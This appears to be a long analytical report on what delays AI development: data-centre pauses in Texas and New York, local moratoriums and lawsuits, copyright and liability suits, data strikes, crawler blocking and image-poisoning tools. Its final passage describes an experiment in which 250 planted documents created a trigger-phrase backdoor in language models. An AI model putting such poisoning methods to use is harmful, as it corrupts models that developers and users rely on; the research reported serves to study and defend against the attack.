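Texas delayed data centres at the grid connection rather than at the zoning hearing. The grid operator, ERCOT, had just designed a new process for users that want 75 megawatts or more. It has roughly five steps:

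1. The developer requests a connection, posts a financial security and declares that its project meets the entry conditions.
2. ERCOT sorts the projects into two tiers and excludes the rest.
3. It studies the accepted projects together to plan the transmission lines they need. The first group is called Batch Zero.
4. The developer signs a connection contract and pays for the equipment that links it to the grid.
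5. ERCOT authorises the finished data centre to draw power.

On 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered his audit of data centres, ERCOT suspended both the Batch Zero study and the final authorisations. Without final authorisation, a developer can't switch on a finished building, so each day of the pause delays its opening by a day. Suspending the study may not delay a project due to open in 2029 if its transformers will arrive late anyway.

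Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes the audit's two parts. ERCOT checks what developers declared to enter Batch Zero, and can remove any project whose declaration was materially false. It also asks every unconnected data centre of 25 megawatts or more about its water, power, public subsidies, owners and effects on neighbours.

Developers had little reason to leave the queue. Most large developers had to post $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, ten days before the pause, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt campus, that is $50 million. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would get back only 20 percent of what remained after paying the utility's costs, or at most $10 million for a campus of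 that size.

On 21 September, Abbott added a second pause by telling the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects a widely shared story that Texas had since lifted its freeze. Only the environmental pause has ended, and the commission was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after that pause began. As of 28 November, ERCOT had not published a notice lifting the grid pause, which had lasted almost four months. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December, and the utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

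The pauses have delayed capacity in Texas, but there is little sign so far that they have led to much of it being cancelled. In September ERCOT provisionally accepted 362 projects for Batch Zero, with a combined demand of 194 gigawatts, and excluded another 373, with a combined demand of 302 gigawatts. The state's record demand is only about 91 gigawatts, so developers could not have connected most of these projects soon anyway. If the audit removes projects that nobody will build, it could even shorten the wait for the rest.

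### What New York passed and what Hochul ordered

New York's legislature and its governor both wanted a pause of about a year, but the legislature also wanted permanent rules. Apart from the size thresholds and legal form described earlier, its bill and Governor Hochul's order differ on these points:

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Public research | Hospitals, research centres and educational institutions |
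| Electricity | Separate rates for data centres, and 90 percent renewable power by 2040 | Agencies study a fund through which developers would pay for the grid |
| Local benefits | Developers must pay for community programmes | The state drafts a model for towns to use in negotiations |

Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said she wanted to act sooner, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) reports that Assemblyman Bill Conrad, who voted for it, expected amendments and said such bills often aren't signed until December.

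Hochul's order probably holds up a 500-megawatt data centre that Stream Data Centers wants to build in Genesee County. The day before she signed the order, opponents of the project, including more than 30 legislators and several local groups, asked the environmental department to withhold permits until it met its environmental and cultural review requirements. Stream could have tried to meet those requirements faster by hiring more consultants, but it can't speed up a statewide review that way.

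The order halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). At $10 billion per gigawatt, a typical price for buildings without servers, that is about 1 gigawatt, close to the 0.8 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis estimated the pause would delay. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that companies would invest in other states instead.

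Google's two halted data centres in Finland show that an environmental review can stop a project even after a rich company has committed to a site. New York's order is less strict in this respect because it exempts applications that were already complete.

### Projects that moved or changed

Tract's $14 billion proposal in Arizona, described earlier, is a clear example of displacement. Tract found another site nearby within three months, although announcing a data centre does not guarantee that it will be built.

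Project Blue, also in Arizona, lost its likely tenant after the developer changed the design. Beale Infrastructure wanted to build up to ten buildings on 290 acres near Tucson and cool them with the city's reclaimed water. After local officials objected and the project lost access to that water, Beale switched to air cooling. Amazon, which had shown interest, considered this unacceptable and left. Two local politicians said that seven or eight other companies might take its place, according to Black Enterprise's *Amazon Deads Data Center Proposal Citing Lack Of Interest*. If one of them does, the dispute will have moved the capacity from Amazon to another company, perhaps one that also trains AI models.

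In 2025 Amazon withdrew a proposal for a 7.2-million-square-foot campus in Louisa County, Virginia, after residents protested about water and the rural landscape. But it kept building two other campuses there, which did not need the same permits or public hearings because the county had zoned land for data centres in 2018. TechTarget's *AWS tables Virginia data center after community pushback* describes those two campuses as part of an $11 billion investment.

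A withdrawal may also be temporary. Amazon dropped a planned campus at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland in the summer of 2026, and the county then considered a six-month moratorium, but News From The States noted that Amazon could submit a new proposal.

### How developers avoid or settle a dispute

The Louisa case shows why developers look for land already zoned for data centres, as Google did in Michigan. Changing city limits can also help developers, as it did for SpaceX in Brownsville. But the supply of land with building rights can shrink. In Loudoun, developers with an old right to build lose that right if they change the project substantially, and some supervisors want to end the remaining exemptions.

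Developers can avoid the grid queue by building a private power plant. Abbott's audit may not apply to data centres that never connect to ERCOT, or to those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. However, a large power plant needs an air permit, so the environmental pause probably delayed some developers that had chosen private power to save time.

Developers also offer land, money or tax revenue. Most do so to win approval, but Amazon gave Loudoun all of its concessions in exchange for a way out. New York wants to make such offers routine. Its model agreement will include a developer-funded pot that communities could spend on things like childcare or cheaper energy, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which is hostile to the state's order. In October President Trump called for AI companies to pay local people a dividend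 and supply their own electricity. If this became normal, it would probably win over some opponents, but data centres would cost more to build.

The Trump administration has also promised lighter federal permitting for projects costing more than $500 million, and wants data centres on federal land. Faster federal permits would have done little to help Amazon in Loudoun or the developers in Stafford and Prince William, because county boards and state courts decided those cases.

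Opponents can respond to all of these moves at elections, though a politician who fears voters may delay a project without cancelling it. In Frederick County, Maryland, anger over data centres upset the 2026 primary elections. The county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, then paused data centre development until the end of the year, but the county still plans to go ahead with a 2,500-acre campus.

### Suits against counties

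Developers can also sue. Within days of Loudoun's pause, two companies were suing the county over earlier refusals, for a combined $344 million. FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* describes both lawsuits.

County supervisors refused to let Quantum Park put two data centres on the sites of stormwater ponds inside an existing technology campus. Quantum argues that zoning approvals from 1998 already allow data centres there, and that it only asked to change where the buildings would stand. County staff and the planning commission supported the application, and nobody spoke against it at the meeting where the supervisors refused it. The supervisors had approved a similar project across the street in March 2025. Quantum blames "the fickle wind of politics" and claims at least $184 million.

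OX, the other company, can build data centres by right on its land but needs a substation to power them. The supervisors refused the substation in September. OX argues that the refusal took away its right to build and was based on reasons the zoning ordinance doesn't allow. It is claiming $160 million. The county says it had valid land-use reasons in both cases, and no court has ruled on either.

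The threat of a lawsuit can influence a county's decisions. Two Loudoun supervisors want to end the exemption for 23 planned but unbuilt data centres. The board postponed the vote because it feared being sued, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

### Where local moratoriums are legally weak

A moratorium on all applications is somewhat easier to defend in court than the refusal of a single one. Courts usually want evidence in the record when a board decides a particular case, but give it more freedom when it makes a general rule. The Legal 500 nevertheless lists several ways to challenge a moratorium, and notes that there are still few court decisions on moratoriums for data centres.

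A developer can challenge a moratorium by arguing that the local government had no power to adopt it. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) contrasts Maryland, where counties have broad powers of their own, with Virginia, where Dillon's Rule limits counties to the powers the state gives them. In Virginia, Stafford officials concluded that they could not legally halt applications already under review. Loudoun relied on an existing state law that lets counties delay some applications, but the county makes exceptions when a legal deadline for a decision is close. In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer is challenging a moratorium on large electricity connections, arguing that only the state's utility commission may regulate demand for power.

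Many courts hold that a council can't suspend an ordinance just by passing a resolution. A pause on data-centre development could also be invalid if it defines "data centre" so broadly that it covers a local business's server room.

Long moratoriums are also more vulnerable in court. Courts often accept a pause of up to about twelve months if officials use the time to write new rules. They scrutinise a pause more closely if it is longer or if the promised studies never happen, because it may in effect be a permanent ban. Prince George's County in Maryland, which adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026, is therefore taking a greater legal risk than Loudoun.

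Finally, a developer may claim a vested right to finish a project under the old rules because the project is already far enough along. States differ on how far along it must be. In some, owning land and holding a permit isn't enough, and the developer must have started physical work. This is a problem for data-centre developers, who spend heavily on land, engineering and power agreements before they break ground.

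Local governments can reduce the legal risks of a moratorium by keeping it short, defining its targets narrowly and sparing projects that already have approval. Orange County, Florida, drafted a twelve-month pause that exempts approved data centres, according to WFTV's *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County* (2026). But each of these precautions lets more data centres through, so the moratoriums most likely to survive in court are also those that delay AI developers least.

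A one-year pause may expire before a judge rules on a lawsuit against it. The threat of damages matters more, especially in small places. Loudoun's yearly revenue from data centres is nearly four times the $344 million at stake, so it could pay if it lost both suits. A rural township facing a claim of that size might settle long before trial.

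## What lawsuits have cost AI developers

Lawsuits can hurt even a developer with plenty of sites and power. A court order against an AI model could apply in every data centre that runs it, rather than stopping one building as a refused zoning permit does. Copyright owners brought most of the early lawsuits. People who say a chatbot harmed them or their children have since sued too, as have groups objecting to pollution from data centres' power plants.

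### What a court can do to a developer

The most powerful remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a judge forbade a developer to train on unlicensed work, the developer would have to license or remove much of its training data before starting its next model, however much money it had. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, thinks training on huge collections of text might stop being feasible if courts ruled that it was not fair use, the main defence in American copyright law.

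Injunctions are hard to win because an American plaintiff generally has to show that money could not make up for the harm and that the order would serve the public interest. In Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, the founder of a publishers' licensing coalition points out that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed licensing deals with publishers. Such deals help publishers argue that unpaid copying harms a real market, but they also weaken the case for an injunction, because if articles have a market price, money can probably compensate their owners.

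Courts can act quickly when a plaintiff meets the test for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. In 2026 Anthropic won one against the US Department of Defense, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an article in The Rio Times by an automated newsroom, reports that media groups in Brazil and Norway say courts there suspended new terms from Meta.

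A judge could also order a developer to destroy data or models. In October 2026 Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic over song lyrics. News Anyway's *Sony and Warner Chappell Sue Anthropic Over Claude Music Training* (2026) reports that the publishers want Anthropic to destroy all infringing copies and account fully for its training data. Anthropic denies the claims. Deleting lyrics from a dataset would be easy, but if a judge treated the trained model as a copy, Anthropic might have to train a new one. Even that order could have little effect if the case took three years, because hardly anyone may still be using the model by then.

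The table ranks these and the weaker effects of a lawsuit by how long a delay each could cause.

| Effect of a lawsuit | How it could delay the next model | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against training | The developer must find other data or win an appeal first | Not ordered in the main American fair-use rulings |
| Destruction of models or data | The developer must train again | Music publishers have asked for the destruction of copies |
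| Damages | Less money for compute | Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |
| Doubt among investors | Capital becomes dearer or unavailable | One start-up closed |
| Licence fees | Less money for compute each year | Large developers already pay some publishers |
| Disclosure of documents | Staff spend time on it, and other plaintiffs get evidence | Internal memos at OpenAI and Microsoft became public |
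| Management time | Executives have less time for other work | Microsoft's chief executive gave evidence |

The effects near the bottom have occurred most often, and rich companies can bear them most easily.

### The copyright rulings

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Updated U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies* (2026) counted 80 American cases on 7 February 2026 and projected more than 100 by the end of the year. The total passed 100 by May and, according to the same website's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), reached 139 by 31 August. Plaintiffs filed eight more in November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

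These totals exaggerate the number of separate disputes. The website's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) counts every case filed, even if a court later combines it with others. It also includes suits against Anna's Archive, a pirate library rather than an AI developer.

Most of the cases depend on fair use, which lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the work's market. They are more likely to allow a use that is transformative, or serves a new purpose.

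Two judges in California ruled on the training of large language models on books within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books and scanning print books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books to train models would often be illegal and that companies would generally have to pay. A plaintiff with better evidence of lost sales might therefore win before the same judge.

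Developers did worse in the first ruling by a federal appeals court, on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had used headnotes (editors' short summaries of points of law) from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the court found the use commercial and barely transformative. ROSS could have used the judges' opinions, which are free, but chose the headnotes because they were easier. The court also considered the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

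That last point could help other copyright owners. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which only found existing passages, from systems that generate new text. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026), a consensus was forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. He then accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In mid-November, almost three years after the Times sued, he had still not ruled on fair use. The losing side can appeal once he rules.

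The case has already exposed a lot of internal correspondence. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* describes memos in which a Microsoft research director warned that AI products threatened the businesses that supply their content. The head of ChatGPT at OpenAI wrote that the product was "largely substitutive" for publishers. Microsoft's own figures showed that up to 93 percent fewer people clicked through to the Times from its chatbot than from its search engine.

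Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. One told Digiday that the admission about substitution probably destroys the fair-use defence, while others thought the documents damaging but not decisive. OpenAI replied with an expert's finding that only 24 of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, reproduced the publishers' text verbatim, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the figure is right, it is good evidence against the charge that ChatGPT often repeats articles, but ChatGPT can still draw readers away from a newspaper's website without repeating its exact words.

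Wilf-Townsend argues that slow cases favour developers because businesses come to depend on AI while a case is pending. Each year, a ruling against training would do more economic damage, and judges become less willing to make one. He compares the pace of the Times case with Anthropic's growth. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly doubled. Over the same period, the case went from a letter about some of Microsoft's output logs (docket entry 1,082) to a letter about an expert's deposition (entry 1,266).

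The US government made a similar argument in September. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department told Stein a ruling for the publishers would hinder American prosperity and also cited national security. These arguments do not bind him, but they could influence his view of fair use and any later decision on an injunction.

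### What the settlement cost Anthropic

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a December 2025 trial over the pirated books. Damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright recovery in American history. Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.

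The burden of a fixed sum depends on how fast a company grows. Wilf-Townsend gives Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at three dates:

| Date | Run rate | Time needed to take in $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of 2025 | $4 billion | 4.5 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 2 months |
| End of March 2026 | Nearly $20 billion | 4 weeks |

If revenue grew steadily between the first two dates, the run rate was between $5 billion and $6 billion when Alsup approved the deal. The settlement equalled three to four months' revenue at that point, and about one month's revenue six months later. But a company that spends most of its revenue on compute would need much longer to cover the settlement from profits.

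At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion a gigawatt, the $1.5 billion settlement would buy about 34 megawatts of computing capacity. A developer that planned to have one gigawatt and paid for the whole settlement by buying less would be 3.4 percent short. If its capacity was growing fourfold a year, the delay would be about nine days by the formula given earlier. If investors covered the cost, there might be no delay.

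Larger penalties remain possible. Music publishers sued Anthropic in January 2026 for more than $3 billion over 20,000 works, and Sony and Warner Chappell are seeking up to $150,000 per song. In the OpenAI litigation, publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the Bartz price of $3,000 per work, that would be about $32 billion, roughly one and a half times OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025.

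A penalty of that size could delay OpenAI's next models. But the Bartz price was for pirated books, on which Anthropic had already lost, and the publishers still have to defeat OpenAI's fair-use defence. Stein has also narrowed some of their claims. Plaintiffs who can't be sure of winning often accept much less than the maximum. The Bartz class could have claimed $72 billion, at $150,000 a book, and settled for about 2 percent of that.

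### Whether a suit has delayed a frontier model

There is no sign so far that the copyright lawsuits have slowed the leading AI developers. Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* ended with an order to stop training, and Judge Stein has not yet ruled. Wilf-Townsend, who hopes courts will find that training is fair use, wrote in May 2026 that developers seemed to be training on copyrighted work as before, with no obvious harm from the legal uncertainty.

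Outsiders could easily miss a short delay. If a developer spends a month removing doubtful books from a dataset, it has little reason to tell anyone, and it may be able to do the work while it waits for chips. Legal disputes would then resemble late permits, which delay a project only when they are on its critical path.

Small companies are more vulnerable. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in 2020. Within a year, ROSS announced that it would close and blamed the lawsuit. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) dates the appeal ruling to more than six years after the suit began, with damages still undecided.

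### Chatbot harms and gas turbines

In a product-liability suit, the plaintiff claims that a defective product caused an injury. Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation, helped bring several such suits against OpenAI in 2026. In June a mother sued, alleging that ChatGPT had prioritised engagement over responding to suicide threats. In July a man who had survived a suicide attempt alleged that OpenAI had ignored its own research and left out critical safeguards. More families and users sued in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

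Parents' lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who used AI heavily may have led OpenAI to announce ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, but the company could have wanted such a product anyway. A version for teenagers wouldn't necessarily delay the next model, because a company can add safeguards to a chatbot while it trains a new system. The suits have had no clear effect on prices.

Product-liability claims have one advantage over the Bartz settlement as a way to slow AI development. They can grow with the number of users, whereas the settlement was a single payment for past conduct, which matters less as a company's revenue grows. If juries made OpenAI pay for a steady share of serious harms, its legal costs would rise with its sales, and it would have a lasting reason to test its products longer before release.

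Liability could also reduce demand. Wilf-Townsend thinks that companies unsure of their liability may avoid AI tools in health care until the rules are clearer. Developers would then lose some customers even if no court ruled against them, though health care is only one of many markets for a general-purpose model.

A legal challenge to xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, came too late to postpone its opening. In June 2025, when the data centre was already running, the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act for running gas turbines there without permits. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Emission limits may have raised xAI's costs, but it could pass some of these on through the rent it charges Anthropic for the site.

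An environmental suit would be far more powerful if a judge ordered a developer to switch off turbines that it couldn't replace. The computers would stop that day and stay off until the developer found other power. This is probably the most direct way for a lawsuit to interrupt training, although a developer with another site could move the work there.

### Whether to fund lawsuits

In 2023, Remmelt Ellen proposed that people worried about extinction fund lawsuits, partly because lawsuits could work faster than a global pause. A pause requires many governments and companies to agree, whereas each lawsuit involves a few parties and a court with established procedures for reaching a decision. Plaintiffs could also bring many cases at once, so one defeat would not end the campaign. Ellen particularly wanted to prepare a careful case in the European Union, where the law on commercial data mining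 seemed stronger. Ellen thought the artists who sued in the United States had filed too quickly and made technical mistakes.

One reader doubted that lawsuits were fast enough and asked whether any would finish within six to twelve months, and predicted that OpenAI would use appeals to delay any real consequences until it was too late. The record since then mostly supports this. Even *Bartz*, which was relatively quick, took two years from the first complaint in 2024 to final approval of the settlement.

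Ellen conceded that a lost case can set a precedent that helps the companies. Even a case that wins money can do this. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* won $1.5 billion, but Anthropic now cites Alsup's ruling as authority for training on books, and the Justice Department relied on it in the Times case. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind others, so a better-argued case could still succeed elsewhere.

A settlement can also make it easier to continue the practice it punishes. The Bartz settlement covers only Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025 and excludes its models' outputs, so it does not license future training. But Alsup had already accepted that Anthropic can lawfully buy a print book, scan it and train on it, which costs much less than $3,000. Once developers know which sources are legal and what the others cost, they can budget for the expense and keep training.

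The reader who thought lawsuits were too slow also warned Ellen that fair payment might satisfy artists without making AI any safer. Ellen answered that artists want the right to refuse, too. Some probably do, but the Times' spokesman said in September 2026 that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", and authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of the books in the Bartz settlement. A campaign to slow AI can't count on these plaintiffs to turn down a good offer and hold out for an injunction.

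The cost of licences and lawyers also weighs more heavily on small developers. R Street Institute's *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that only the largest companies can survive many lawsuits and settlements, so new competitors will drop out. R Street favours free markets and opposes broad liability for AI, but what happened to ROSS fits its argument. If legal costs drive out small developers while the largest ones sign licences, frontier AI may advance just as fast, with fewer companies developing it. An injunction against all unlicensed training would restrict the largest developers too, though they could still outbid everyone else for the best data.

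Some people who wanted to slow AI opposed the plan for a different reason. One commenter thought nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic employees at the laboratories and achieve little. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had helped the laboratories grow without giving outsiders any leverage over them.

Donors' money would probably also achieve less in copyright cases now than it would have in 2023, when Ellen saw that artists were short of funds. By late 2026 the plaintiffs included the Times, Sony and Warner Chappell, which can pay their own lawyers. Lawyers for ordinary authors can expect a share of a large settlement, and in *Bartz* the court awarded the authors' lawyers more than $101 million. Extra funding would make more difference to cases that seek an injunction and little money, because lawyers who work for a share of the damages have no reason to take such cases.

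## Experiments on withholding and spoiling training data

People whose work is used to train AI models can try to withhold it from developers or make it useless for training, without waiting for a court to stop its use. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Leverage* that companies' dependence on public data gives the public power over them, because people can reduce, stop, redirect or manipulate what they contribute. If this made models learn less well, AI would advance more slowly.

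People can withdraw data that a company already holds, for example by deleting an account. They can also block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for training, or alter their work before publishing it so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. Researchers have tested all three methods, but mostly on systems much smaller or simpler than frontier models.

### Data strikes on a film recommender

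A data strike is a collective refusal to supply data. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender, using a public dataset of a million ratings from 6,040 people. They deleted all the ratings of a randomly chosen group and trained the recommender on the rest. If a person had liked 20 of the films set aside for testing, the researchers counted how many of those 20 appeared in the recommender's top 20 for that person. Strikers could still use the service, but without their ratings it ranked films for them by average rating.

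With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4 percent of the films people liked. When 30 percent of users went on strike, this fell only to 76.7 percent. But ranking films by average rating for everybody would have cost only 1.4 percentage points, because people had mostly rated films they enjoyed. The strike therefore destroyed half of the benefit of personalisation. The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the simulation with 20 times as many ratings:

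| Benefit of personalisation lost in a 30 percent strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The bottom row is the better guide to what a strike could do to a language model. A film service needs a person's own ratings to recommend films to her, so a striker spoils her own recommendations. A novelist who keeps her books out of a training set can still ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and get about as good an answer as before. Strikers can only damage the chatbot by making it worse for everyone, and in the simulations that effect shrank by five-sixths when the dataset grew twentyfold. On the larger dataset, 77 percent of users had to strike before the others lost a quarter of the benefit.

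Even 30 percent of Netflix's subscribers would have been about 55 million people, Quartz calculated. The researchers conceded in an article for Northwestern University (2021) that a strike big enough to bring down a large search engine might be too hard to organise. They thought strikes would be much more powerful if the law were changed to make companies remove deleted data from their models.

Strikes by small groups had the most effect when the members had something in common. When half of the horror fans went on strike, recommendations for the remaining horror fans worsened about seven times as much as those for other users, though those fans still lost only 0.24 percent of their hits. Vincent wrote in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (March 2026) that damaging the general capabilities of AI models through collective action is "harder than ever before", because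 so many people contribute to the training data. He saw more promise in withholding rare kinds of data.

### Blocking crawlers

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a public file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind three large public collections of training text. The share of text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to 5–7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, it rose from under 3 percent to 20–33 percent, and news sites accounted for much of the change.

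Websites blocked some developers' crawlers more than others. In the largest sources of one collection of training data, sites holding 25.9 percent of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites holding 13.3 percent barred Anthropic's and sites holding 4.1 percent barred Meta's. This difference could slow one developer relative to another without depriving the industry of the text.

More recent counts show that most ordinary sites still don't block AI crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five central European countries in October 2026. Only 0.70 percent of the German sites and 3.82 percent of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. These figures are somewhat too low, because the site lists came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and so left out many sites that block its crawler. Popular sites block more often. *When Search Eats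 the Web* (2026) cites rates of about 25 percent for the top thousand websites and 10 percent for the top million.

In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of opt-outs came from a default set by a web platform or hosting company rather than from a choice by the site's owner. Such defaults stayed on at 60 to 95 percent of a company's sites, whereas at most 2.1 percent of owners switched on an optional block. A few web companies could therefore withhold far more text than any campaign that has to persuade owners one at a time. Cloudflare, which routes over 16 percent of internet traffic, moved to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Lawenda describes the change more cautiously, saying that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers.

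Cloudflare can refuse a crawler's request, but robots.txt only works if the crawler obeys it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, watched 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites for 40 days. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than lenient ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that the figure reached 30 percent by the fourth. TollBit sells tools for controlling and charging bots, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its totals also include bots that fetch a page to answer someone's question, so they don't show how often training crawlers ignore robots.txt. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15 percent of page-fetching bots reached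 forbidden addresses on European sites, according to PPC Land. That measure excludes training crawlers, so it isn't evidence that they now comply more often.

Blocking crawlers can also hurt the site. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that collect pages for several purposes, so a site that blocks them to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results. *When Search Eats the Web* reports that blocking AI crawlers reduces large publishers' traffic.

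### What obedient developers would lose

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what would happen if a developer respected every block on AI crawlers. They trained small language models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on a large collection of educational web pages. One model was trained on the whole collection and another on a version without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which held 8 percent of the text. On ten standard tests, the unrestricted model averaged 42.5 percent and the restricted one 42.8. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

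Blocking crawlers doesn't keep all of a site's text out of training data, partly because other sites republish it. After researchers removed every site with a block, passages matching New York Times articles were still about three-quarters as common as before. Common Crawl also keeps pages it copied before their owners objected, so a new block mainly protects new work.

The restricted model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model without any blocked material, then added some of that material late in training. Medical text made a noticeable difference. A developer could license a few medical publishers' archives and add them at the end of training, which would cost money but need not delay the model much.

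These results may understate the loss for a frontier developer. A model this small may be too weak to show the benefit of training on difficult material. All the models also trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sources but not of having less text overall.

### Altering images

*Glaze* (2023) describes a free tool for artists who don't want image generators to copy their style. The tool makes small changes to a picture that mislead a model about the picture's style. The developers acknowledged that a model could still learn from an artist's older, unprotected work, and that they could not guarantee protection against future methods.

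The same team's *Nightshade* (2023) is more aggressive. Training on even a small number of the altered images can make a model respond badly to a particular prompt. The developers give the example of Disney using it to protect pictures of Cinderella. They wanted to give companies a reason to respect opt-outs. If a company detects the altered pictures and leaves them out of training, Nightshade has achieved its purpose, but the company can still train on other pictures.

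Other researchers soon found ways to undo the changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze at its highest setting, along with two similar tools, and found that none of them reliably protected artists. *GLEAN* (2024) presents another removal method and reports that the Glaze team released a more resistant version after earlier attempts to remove its protection. LightShed, a later system used in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), detects the changes that Glaze and Nightshade make and reconstructs a clean image.

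Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to choose a protection when they publish a picture, while a developer can keep the picture and wait for a better tool to remove the protection. Even perfect protection would mostly affect how well models imitate artists, which has little to do with how soon models can write software or do research.

### The 250-document experiment

Altered text seemed at first to be a bigger threat than withheld text. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment so far on data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their percentage of the training data, as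 earlier researchers had assumed.

Researchers trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase, that would make the model produce gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

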